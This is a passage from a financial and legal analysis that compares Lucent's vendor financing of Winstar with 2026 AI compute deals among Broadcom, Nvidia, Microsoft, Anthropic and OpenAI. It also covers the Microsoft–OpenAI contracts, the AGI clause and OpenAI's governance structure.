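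Lucent expected Winstar to repay the loans soon by borrowing elsewhere or selling shares, and in May 2000 Winstar repaid them with a new bank loan and other funds. Up to that point the arrangement had worked, since Lucent had made its sales and recovered its money. Lucent then opened a second $2 billion credit line to keep Winstar as a customer.

### Why cash, revenue and profit move differently

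Suppose a supplier lends a customer $100 million, and the customer spends it all on equipment that cost the supplier $60 million to make. The loan carries 10% interest, which the supplier adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. In the third year, the customer either repays everything or goes bankrupt and pays back only $20 million.

| Year | Supplier's cash | Revenue from equipment | Reported profit |
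|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lends the money and sells the equipment | −$60 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 2: adds interest to the debt | 0 | 0 | $10 million |
| 3: if the customer repays | +$110 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3: if the customer fails | +$20 million | 0 | −$90 million |

Over the three years, the supplier's total profit equals its net cash flow, a gain of $50 million if the customer repays and a loss of $40 million if the customer fails. But in the first year, the supplier reports $100 million of revenue and $40 million of profit while its cash falls by $60 million. If the supplier makes a new loan of this kind every year, its revenue can look healthy until the first large customer defaults.

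Accounting rules are supposed to limit this. A supplier should count a sale as revenue only if it will probably be paid, and it should set money aside for the losses it expects on its loans. But both rules rely on the supplier's own judgement of whether the customer will pay, and the supplier has a strong interest in keeping that customer.

### Winstar's purchases at the end of the quarter

By 2000, Lucent was struggling to meet its quarterly revenue targets. Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months, and some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

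The worst case was a software sale in September 2000, which grew from Lucent's first proposal of $25 million to $135 million within nine days. Winstar agreed to pay the list price although its contract entitled it to a lower one. David Ackerman, who arranged the purchase for Winstar, had told his boss, "There is not much I can give them that we really need." The trial judge, Joel Rosenthal, later found that less than $20 million of the software was of value to Winstar. Lucent also gave Winstar credits to pay for the software, dated after the end of the quarter so that Lucent could book nearly the whole sale at once.

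Winstar had some power over Lucent too. That same month, Lucent refused to pay about $65 million for the subsidiary's work. Winstar threatened to drop the software deal, and Lucent agreed to pay.

The second credit agreement let Lucent demand that Winstar refinance its loans if they passed $500 million, and the September purchases pushed them over that limit. Lucent held off on making this demand, which would have shown other lenders how weak Winstar was. In December the German company Siemens, one of Lucent's competitors, lent Winstar $200 million, and private investors put in $270 million. The credit agreement required Winstar to pay the Siemens money to Lucent. Winstar asked to keep at least half, but Lucent threatened to stop lending, and on 7 December Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million.

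In March 2001 Lucent refused to pay about $62 million for the subsidiary's latest work. According to CNNfn's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001), Lucent declared Winstar in default on 16 April, and Winstar missed $75 million of interest payments the next day. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April and sued Lucent for $10 billion. A Lucent spokesman called the suit frivolous. Gregson (2001) pointed out in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* that Winstar had needed Lucent's money to repay its lenders, including Lucent.

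Lucent's refusal probably determined when Winstar failed, but with debts of about $6.3 billion, Winstar would have been in serious trouble anyway. RCR Wireless' *IDT picks up Winstar* reports that the phone company IDT bought the business for $30 million in cash and $12.5 million in shares. IDT's chairman put Winstar's assets at almost $5 billion and its annual revenue at about $200 million.

Other customers also failed. Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year and $1.3 billion in 2002. Its revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, according to Tunguz, although part of the fall came from spinning off businesses.

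### What the courts found about control

Winstar's bankruptcy trustee, who collected money for its creditors, took over the lawsuit. Rosenthal heard 39 witnesses over 21 days and ruled against Lucent in 2005. He concluded that it had used Winstar as "a mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues".

The largest claim concerned the $188.2 million. A trustee can recover certain payments that a company made to a creditor in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, so that one creditor doesn't gain at the expense of the rest. The period extends to a year if the creditor was an "insider". Winstar had paid Lucent about four months before the bankruptcy, so the trustee could recover the money only if Lucent was an insider.

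US bankruptcy law lists directors, officers and anyone "in control" as insiders, along with companies that hold at least 20% of the votes. Lucent argued that a creditor outside these categories could be an insider only if it had managed Winstar's daily operations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, holding that actual control is necessary only for the "in control" category. A creditor can also be an insider if it has a close relationship with the borrower and the two do not deal at arm's length (as independent parties, each looking after its own interests).

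Lucent said it had only bargained hard and used its rights under the contract. The appeals judges contrasted Lucent with a creditor in an earlier case, who could have shut down a borrower's business and used that power to get security for an existing debt. That court had not treated the creditor as an insider, because lenders normally protect their loans. Lucent had gone further and used its loans to sell Winstar things it didn't need.

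Lucent had to return the $188.2 million and pay about $62 million for the work it had refused to pay for. Its remaining claims, roughly $900 million, were ranked behind those of Winstar's other creditors. Rosenthal had also ranked them behind some of the shareholders, but the appeals court reversed that part. Only about $21 million of the claims had much chance of being paid, so the lower ranking made little difference to the rest.

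In a wider case, the SEC (2004), the US regulator of financial markets, alleged that Lucent had improperly counted about $1.15 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, in at least ten transactions. One was the Winstar software sale, which the SEC put at $125 million. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate.

The court based its insider ruling on Lucent's loans, supply contracts and behaviour, not on shares or board seats. A cloud provider or chipmaker could therefore be an insider of an AI developer without having any voting rights. Lending to a customer would not be enough by itself, and a trustee would also need evidence of one-sided deals like the software sale.

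### Broadcom's notes

The closest match in 2026 to Lucent's loans is Broadcom's plan to lend Anthropic money to lease TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom has developed with Google over several generations. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU computing capacity for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that convertible notes could cover about a third of the cost.

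Under the contract Rijo describes, which took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note instead of cash when it owes quarterly rent. It can't use the notes for anything else. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and left it outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

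Like the supplier in the example, Broadcom would have provided equipment in return for a promise of repayment. Unlike that supplier, it can convert the notes into Anthropic shares. If it did, Anthropic would never repay the loan in cash, and Broadcom would in effect have accepted shares as payment for its chips.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's two roles create potential conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Anthropic has also deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Winstar had a similar problem, because Lucent stopped lending to it when it most needed the money.

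Broadcom depends on Anthropic as well. Trend's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic could account for about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Broadcom expects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue that financial year, so Anthropic's share would be roughly $38 billion.

Like Lucent, Broadcom has looked for others to provide the money. In August 2026 it was in talks to raise more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and other customers (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). Forkast describes a $35 billion deal from June in which a separate company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Outside lenders supply the cash, but Broadcom still bears much of the risk because it backs about $30 billion of that company's debt and must cover the gap if Anthropic defaults or the chips sell for too little.

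Forkast is only partly right to call this arrangement off-balance-sheet. Anthropic may not have to record the separate company's debt as its own, but under US accounting rules it must record a long lease as a liability once the lease begins.

### What Nvidia finally agreed

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has scaled back two widely reported plans to support OpenAI. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in early 2026.

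Nvidia also negotiated a guarantee for a huge OpenAI data centre in Ohio. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported in mid-August that the planned guarantee had fallen from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Days later, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gave the final figure as up to $105 billion for the first phase. Nvidia also put $1.5 billion into SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

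| Early plan | What Nvidia agreed |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | $30 billion of shares |
| $250 billion guarantee in Ohio | Up to $105 billion, for the first phase only |

The old figures remain in circulation. As late as October, Trend still described a $250 billion guarantee as under negotiation.

The two numbers in the right-hand column shouldn't be added together, because Nvidia pays cash for shares upfront but pays out on a guarantee only if someone else fails to pay. A guarantee can still increase Nvidia's sales, because it helps developers and their landlords borrow money for data centres, which need chips. Nvidia also buys stakes in cloud companies that use its chips, and rents back capacity they can't rent to others. If those companies struggled, Nvidia would lose sales and money on its guarantees at the same time as its stakes lost value.

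### Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI

At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion. Their commercial agreements had brought Microsoft $24.1 billion over the previous year. Bishop reports that they brought in $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

The $6.0 billion equals about three months of OpenAI's purchases at the year's average rate. Large business customers often take a month or two to pay, so the amount isn't alarming in itself. But until OpenAI pays, Microsoft is financing these purchases while also owning shares in the company.

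Microsoft's own investment could have funded less than half of this revenue. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion since 2019, so even if OpenAI had saved all of it to spend in that one year, at least $12.2 billion would have come from elsewhere. Some of that came from OpenAI's customers. But Amazon and Nvidia also put $80 billion into OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI may be using one supplier's investment to pay another supplier.

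### What the investors' accounts show

An investor's accounts treat its stake in one of three ways, depending on how much influence it has.

| Treatment | When it applies | Effect on the investor's profit | The investor's sales to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value | Little influence | Changes with the value of the shares | Count as revenue |
| Equity method | Significant influence, usually presumed from 20% of the votes | Includes its share of the developer's profit or loss | Count as revenue |
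| Consolidation | Control | Includes the developer's results, less other owners' share | Disappear |

Under fair value accounting, a provider that paid $10 billion for 10% of a developer reports a $10 billion gain if new investors value the developer at $200 billion, even though the provider receives no cash. If the developer isn't publicly traded, the new price often comes from its latest sale of shares. The provider may buy shares in that sale and so help set the value of the shares it already owns.

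Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic, in a quarter when its net profit was $21.2 billion. Earlier that year, Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company, probably Anthropic. Gains on Amazon's unconverted Anthropic notes, however, increase the equity on its balance sheet but count toward profit only when it converts or sells the notes.

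Microsoft uses the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. Under this method, a provider that owns 25% of a developer records a $2.5 billion loss when the developer loses $10 billion, but still counts everything it sells to the developer as revenue. Outsiders can use the provider's accounts to estimate a private developer's losses. Microsoft reported that OpenAI reduced its net profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Microsoft's share was 27%, OpenAI lost at least $11 billion that quarter. In the next quarter, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI because OpenAI had reorganised its ownership, so the gain is a poor measure of how OpenAI's business was doing.

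If Microsoft consolidated OpenAI, the circular revenue would disappear from its accounts. The two would report as one group, so most of the $24.1 billion would be eliminated as a transfer within it. The group would instead count OpenAI's revenue from outside customers.

A company sometimes has to consolidate another even if it doesn't own most of its votes. This applies when the other business's shareholders have put in too little money to absorb its likely losses, or have no real say in how it runs. A company must consolidate such a business if it directs the activities that most affect the results and stands to gain or lose a significant amount. A cloud provider may well meet the second condition. None of the three cloud providers consolidates OpenAI or Anthropic, which means they and their auditors think someone else makes the developers' main decisions.

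A provider could correctly leave a developer out of its accounts and still force unwanted purchases on it, as Lucent did to Winstar. Accountants ask who has the power to direct a business, whereas the appeals court looked at how Lucent had behaved as a creditor.

Outsiders may also have to piece the facts together from several companies' reports. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, shows why this is hard for the chip leases. Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic. Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees the debt. The investment firm Apollo sponsors the leasing company and holds some of its debt. Each company follows the reporting rules for each of its roles, so no single report covers the whole deal.

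### Does circular spending inflate demand?

Critics say these deals make demand for AI computing look larger than it is. A supplier that lends to its customer may approve purchases that an independent lender would refuse, because it profits from the sale as well as the interest. FTC staff found that cloud partnerships required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's services. The money also depends on very few borrowers, which Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co described as "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

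Defenders reply that the suppliers are paying early for computing that outside customers want. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was well above its spending on computing and infrastructure. AI developers have often been unable to get enough chips, whereas Winstar bought software it didn't need because Lucent wanted sales. Nothing in the reports on Broadcom or Nvidia suggests purchases like that.

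The defenders have the stronger case that demand exists, but demand alone doesn't make the loans safe. Winstar had about 30,000 business customers when it failed. Anthropic's TPU lease averages $25 billion a year, about three-quarters of its annualized revenue in early 2026, and the company has also promised large sums to cloud providers. It can pay if its revenue keeps growing fast. If growth slows, it will still owe the rent, even though its customers are free to leave.

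Lenders would then depend on what they could get for the chips, and in a general slump several of them would be looking for new users for ageing chips at the same time. IDT bought Winstar in such a slump and paid less than 1% of the value its chairman gave for the assets.

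## Microsoft and OpenAI: what the agreements give each side

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has come mostly from contracts about computing, licences and sales, whereas Lucent influenced Winstar because Winstar needed its loans. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contracts several times since 2019. The recent revisions gave OpenAI more freedom, and in return Microsoft got large orders, longer-lasting rights or more predictable income.

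### A limited share of the profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

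Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020 and invested again in 2021. It made a much larger commitment in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its commitments eventually reached $13 billion.

Many articles from that time describe Microsoft as owning 49% of OpenAI. The figure comes from press accounts of the January 2023 deal. According to those accounts, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. While Microsoft received 49%, other investors would also get 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.

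| | Ordinary 49% shareholding | Microsoft's reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| First $17.3 billion of distributed profit | $8.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Later profit | 49%, without limit | 49%, up to the cap |
| Votes | 49% | None |

Microsoft would therefore do better than an ordinary shareholder if OpenAI made modest profits, and worse if it made enormous ones. In December 2023 a Microsoft spokesman said that the company owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of its profit distributions. This described the contract fairly but played down Microsoft's financial interest. Because Microsoft expected almost half of OpenAI's profits, it had nearly the same reason to want OpenAI to succeed as a 49% shareholder would, at least until its returns approached the cap.

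### The AGI clause

The early agreements gave Microsoft licences only to technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, the board would have had to decide which jobs count, how much supervision an autonomous system may need, and whether good test results are enough or the system must do the work itself. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant a system capable of earning early investors about $100 billion in profit. Even that test requires a forecast, since a system could be capable of earning the money years before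 it did.

The AGI clause did not meet Aghion and Bolton's condition that both sides can verify the event that determines control. Microsoft and OpenAI could honestly disagree about whether a model was AGI, and OpenAI's board would have gained commercially from saying that it was.

OpenAI's founders included the AGI clause because they thought AGI could transform society and didn't want one company's commercial rights to extend to it. Since the nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached, OpenAI could keep such a system from Microsoft without having to buy back any rights. But the clause also left every other term that lasted "until AGI" without a predictable end date, which made it hard for either company to plan.

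### What changed in October 2025

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity and accepted a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere, but only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide it.

The next revision was much broader. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped interests with ordinary ownership. In its joint announcement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's new stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. If the reported $92 billion cap was right and had stayed fixed, Microsoft exchanged a claim that could never pay more than that amount for shares already worth more.

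Microsoft was in a strong position to bargain. OpenAI needed its cooperation to replace the old profit interest, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply reduce its planned funding if OpenAI didn't reorganise by the end of the year. OpenAI still obtained a good deal in return. The main commercial terms were:

- OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal.
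- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. This now included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Until AGI, Microsoft's licence would stay exclusive, and Azure would remain the only cloud to offer OpenAI's API, the connection that lets other companies build its models into their own software.
- OpenAI could develop products with other companies and sell those that weren't API products on any cloud. It could also serve US national security customers on any cloud.
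- OpenAI could release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI, computing thresholds would apply, set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The $250 billion order was about 21 times what Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by then. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of September 2026, so the order equals five years of sales at that rate. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match any competing offer, but gained a promise of business on a scale that the old right had never guaranteed.

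The announcement also distinguished "research" from other intellectual property. Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, would last until AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It excluded a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model), its architecture, and the code for running and adjusting it. Microsoft kept its rights to these, so it could go on using OpenAI's finished models after losing the right to learn how OpenAI made new ones.

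### A panel to judge AGI

Under the October terms, OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own judgement. The companies did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

A lot of money depended on the panel's decision. Quartz cites a CNBC source who said that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that applied to all $50 billion of OpenAI's annual sales, OpenAI would pay $10 billion a year, and verification of AGI would end the payments. OpenAI would also be free to offer its API on other clouds, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive licence and its access to research. OpenAI would therefore have had good commercial reasons to declare AGI early, and Microsoft equally good reasons to dispute the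 declaration.

| If the panel verified AGI | Effect under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Revenue share | Ends |
| Azure's exclusive right to the API | Ends |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Exclusivity ends |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End, if they had not already expired |
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Continues through 2032 |
| Microsoft's shares | Unaffected |

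The last two rows show how much weaker the clause had become. Before October 2025, a declaration could have left Microsoft with no right to OpenAI's most advanced systems. Under the later terms, Microsoft would have lost income and exclusivity but could still have built products on those systems.

### From 32.5% to 27%

OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft would have held 32.5% if recent funding rounds were excluded. Microsoft's stake fell to 27% through dilution. When a company issues new shares to others, an existing shareholder has the same number of shares but a smaller percentage of the total.

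The fall in Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to roughly 27% implies that OpenAI's new shares make up about 16.9% of the enlarged company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 shares before the funding rounds and Microsoft held 32.5 of them. If those 32.5 shares are now 27% of the total, the total is about 120.4, so OpenAI issued about 20.4 new shares. Since OpenAI gave the stake only as "roughly" 27%, the new shares' portion could be anywhere from about 15% to 18%.

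Dilution can reduce a shareholder's percentage without reducing the value of its stake. If the new investors had all bought at the $500 billion valuation, they would have paid about $85 billion for their 16.9%, and OpenAI would have been worth $415 billion without their money. Microsoft's stake would have been worth about $135 billion both before the investment, as 32.5% of $415 billion, and after it, as 27% of $500 billion. In practice, some investors bought earlier at lower prices, and existing owners bore the cost.

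The figure fell from the reported 49% to 32.5% because Microsoft swapped a capped share of profits for an uncapped share of the whole company. Microsoft sold nothing and was not diluted at that step. Comparing 49% with 27% is therefore a poor way to measure how its interest changed.

Under the equity method, which Microsoft uses for OpenAI, dilution can produce a profit in the investor's accounts. Suppose an investor owns 30% of a developer with $10 billion of net assets and records its stake at $3 billion. New investors then pay the developer $20 billion for a fifth of the enlarged company. The first investor's stake falls to 24%, but net assets rise to $30 billion, so its share is now $7.2 billion and it reports a gain of $4.2 billion without receiving any cash. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains from OpenAI, mainly because of dilution.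 In the same accounts, it valued all its equity-method investments at only $12.0 billion, less than a tenth of what its OpenAI shares alone were worth in October.

### Amazon's $50 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Quartz, OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud. AWS became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers. At its maximum, Amazon's investment would equal a little over a third of the $138 billion OpenAI promised to spend on AWS.

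Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Its stake of roughly 5% cost about $10 billion per percentage point. Microsoft paid less than $500 million per point because it committed most of its money when OpenAI was far smaller and much more likely to fail.

According to a Financial Times report described by Quartz, Microsoft had considered suing both Amazon and OpenAI because it thought the deal infringed its exclusive rights. The October terms let OpenAI sell some products on any cloud but kept its API on Azure. A platform like Frontier, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models as part of a larger product, probably didn't fit clearly into either category. This is the kind of gap that Grossman and Hart described, and it appeared within four months of a long and carefully negotiated contract.

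Denise Dresser, who leads OpenAI's sales, wrote in an internal memo that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. Many large companies already keep their data with AWS or Google and would rather not move it to Azure to use one supplier's models.

### The April 2026 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter by changing the contract again. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud. Azure would remain its primary cloud and get new products first, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

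Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total limit. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so declaring AGI would not end them.

Quartz and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* both reported that Microsoft had previously been responsible for judging whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI and the expert panel had that responsibility. The Next Web also reported that the new agreement removed the AGI clause entirely, and it certainly removed the clause's main financial effects. AGI may still affect Microsoft's rights to research methods, which were due to end at AGI or in 2030, because the announcement doesn't mention them.

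Each company gave up something of uncertain value. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but an early declaration of AGI could no longer end its revenue share. OpenAI could reach the customers of every cloud provider, but it had to keep paying Microsoft even if it developed AGI. How long the payments last depends heavily on the cap. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year and the 20% rate applied to all of them, a $20 billion cap would end the payments after two years, while a $100 billion cap would have no effect before 2030.

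The Next Web interpreted a fall of about 3% in Microsoft's share price as a sign that investors thought Microsoft had lost more than it gained. Quartz reported a fall of only about 1% on the same day. Movements of this size are common for a large technology company, so the share price is poor evidence of what investors thought.

### How much Microsoft owns now

Microsoft held approximately 27% of OpenAI at the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's filing. That figure predates new investment by Amazon and others and is now out of date, though The Next Web repeated it in April. OpenAI's announcement that month described Microsoft as "a major shareholder" without giving a percentage.

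Microsoft's diluted stake can be roughly estimated. Deutscher reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in the March 2026 round, which included Amazon. If $50 billion bought about 5%, then $122 billion at the same price would buy about 12% and reduce Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 24%. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to come. That would reduce Microsoft's stake by less than half a percentage point, to a little over 23%.

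This calculation assumes that everyone in the March round paid the price implied by Amazon's stake, which is itself a rounded press figure. It also leaves out new shares for employees. Any shares Microsoft bought in the round would raise the result. Deutscher lists Microsoft among the round's investors, but the total Microsoft reported having paid under its $13 billion commitment rose only from $11.7 billion in December to $11.9 billion in June. Microsoft therefore either bought few shares in March or counted them separately.

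At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 23% stake would be worth nearly $290 billion. Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen by about four points since October 2025, while the value of its shares has roughly doubled. Amazon's 5% would be worth about $60 billion.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI have also affected decisions about safety. In a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before OpenAI first released a model, or before either company put it into a product. Staff then recorded in detail the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several models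 this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own review before releasing a product based on one of these models.

An investor without votes doesn't normally take part in decisions about releases. The joint board gave Microsoft detailed knowledge of what OpenAI's models could do and a chance to object before a release. It's less clear how much power this gave Microsoft. A review changes the outcome only if somebody can delay the release. Microsoft explained what started a review and what the teams prepared for it, but didn't say who would decide if the two companies disagreed.

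One known case suggests that the board did not reliably restrain Microsoft. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Nobody had brought the test to the board, so the board couldn't have stopped it, and Microsoft had the model and the computers it needed to go ahead.

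The licence creates a similar problem on a larger scale. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* asks whether OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft. If it does, Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI was holding back, so OpenAI's caution might make little difference. The post also gives a reason to doubt that Microsoft had immediate access to everything. Microsoft launched Bing Chat without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined using human feedback, although that version would presumably have behaved better.

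The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and their weights through 2032. Until AGI or 2030, its research rights also covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. These rights don't necessarily mean that Microsoft receives a copy of a model as soon as training ends. The companies promised safety guardrails for models built after AGI but did not explain what these would be or who would enforce them. If Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about whether such a model was safe, the guardrails would matter far more than the size of Microsoft's stake.

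### Which rights gave Microsoft influence

| | Early agreements | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier | $250 billion order, no right of first refusal | Microsoft is the primary cloud partner |
| Sales of OpenAI's models | Through OpenAI itself and Azure | API only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, with Azure first |
| Licence | Technology before AGI only | Exclusive until AGI, continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
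| Revenue share | Depended on AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Financial stake | Reported 49% of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of the shares | Probably 23% to 24% by late 2026 |

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing was probably the most powerful of these rights. OpenAI couldn't train a larger model unless Microsoft built the data centres for it, so Microsoft's investment plans limited OpenAI's research plans. The exclusivity ended largely because OpenAI asked for more capacity than Microsoft was willing to build.

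Microsoft still has some of this influence as a supplier. It warns investors in its annual report that, while capacity is short, it may change how it allocates computing, what it prioritises and what it charges. The warning covers its partners in general, and OpenAI's contract presumably limits what Microsoft can do to it. OpenAI also has more alternatives than before. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had over $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. If that total counts the Microsoft and Amazon contracts in full, Microsoft accounts for at most 38% of it and Amazon for 21%. OpenAI has also designed a chip with Broadcom for running its models.

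Microsoft's other major source of influence was its control over where OpenAI could sell. This right let Microsoft delay or obstruct a deal with a competitor even when the deal did not involve Microsoft's computers. In the dispute over Amazon, for example, OpenAI had to renegotiate before it could use its new partnership freely. Microsoft gave up the right in April 2026.

The licence has lasted longer and protects the products that Microsoft has built on OpenAI's models, much as IBM's licence to make Intel's chips protected IBM's computers. It doesn't let Microsoft tell OpenAI what to develop, but it strengthens Microsoft in a dispute because OpenAI can't threaten to withdraw the models before 2033. Now that the licence is non-exclusive, though, OpenAI can offer the same models to Microsoft's competitors.

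Microsoft's shares have given it a large financial interest but not control, since OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board. Microsoft has still sometimes influenced major decisions. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then took him back under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Microsoft had no vote, but OpenAI depended on its computing and money. The UK's competition authority spent more than a year examining whether such influence amounted to control.

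In its 2026 annual report, Microsoft writes that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it has such arrangements with. Companies include warnings like this partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement isn't strong evidence about OpenAI in particular. The statement is more accurate for 2026 than it would have been in 2022, when OpenAI had one cloud provider and one main source of money.

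OpenAI won back most of its freedom once SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia were willing to invest. Many of the biotechnology firms that signed agreements when money was scarce had done the same once other investors were willing to fund them. Microsoft had also become less dependent on OpenAI. By April 2026 it was allowed to develop AGI itself and had committed $5 billion to Anthropic.

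## Who controls OpenAI: the foundation, the board and the state attorneys general

In October 2025 Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the nonprofit that controls it did. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation (the original nonprofit, renamed) held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors.

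### How a 26% owner chooses the whole board

The Foundation holds two kinds of shares in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Its ordinary shares entitle it to 26% of any profits the company distributes. It also holds all of the Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these rights. They last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, so it could sell every ordinary share to pay for charitable work and still choose the board. This arrangement is an extreme version of the dual-class structures that Bebchuk and colleagues studied, except that the controller is a charity.

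OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or a major part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares.

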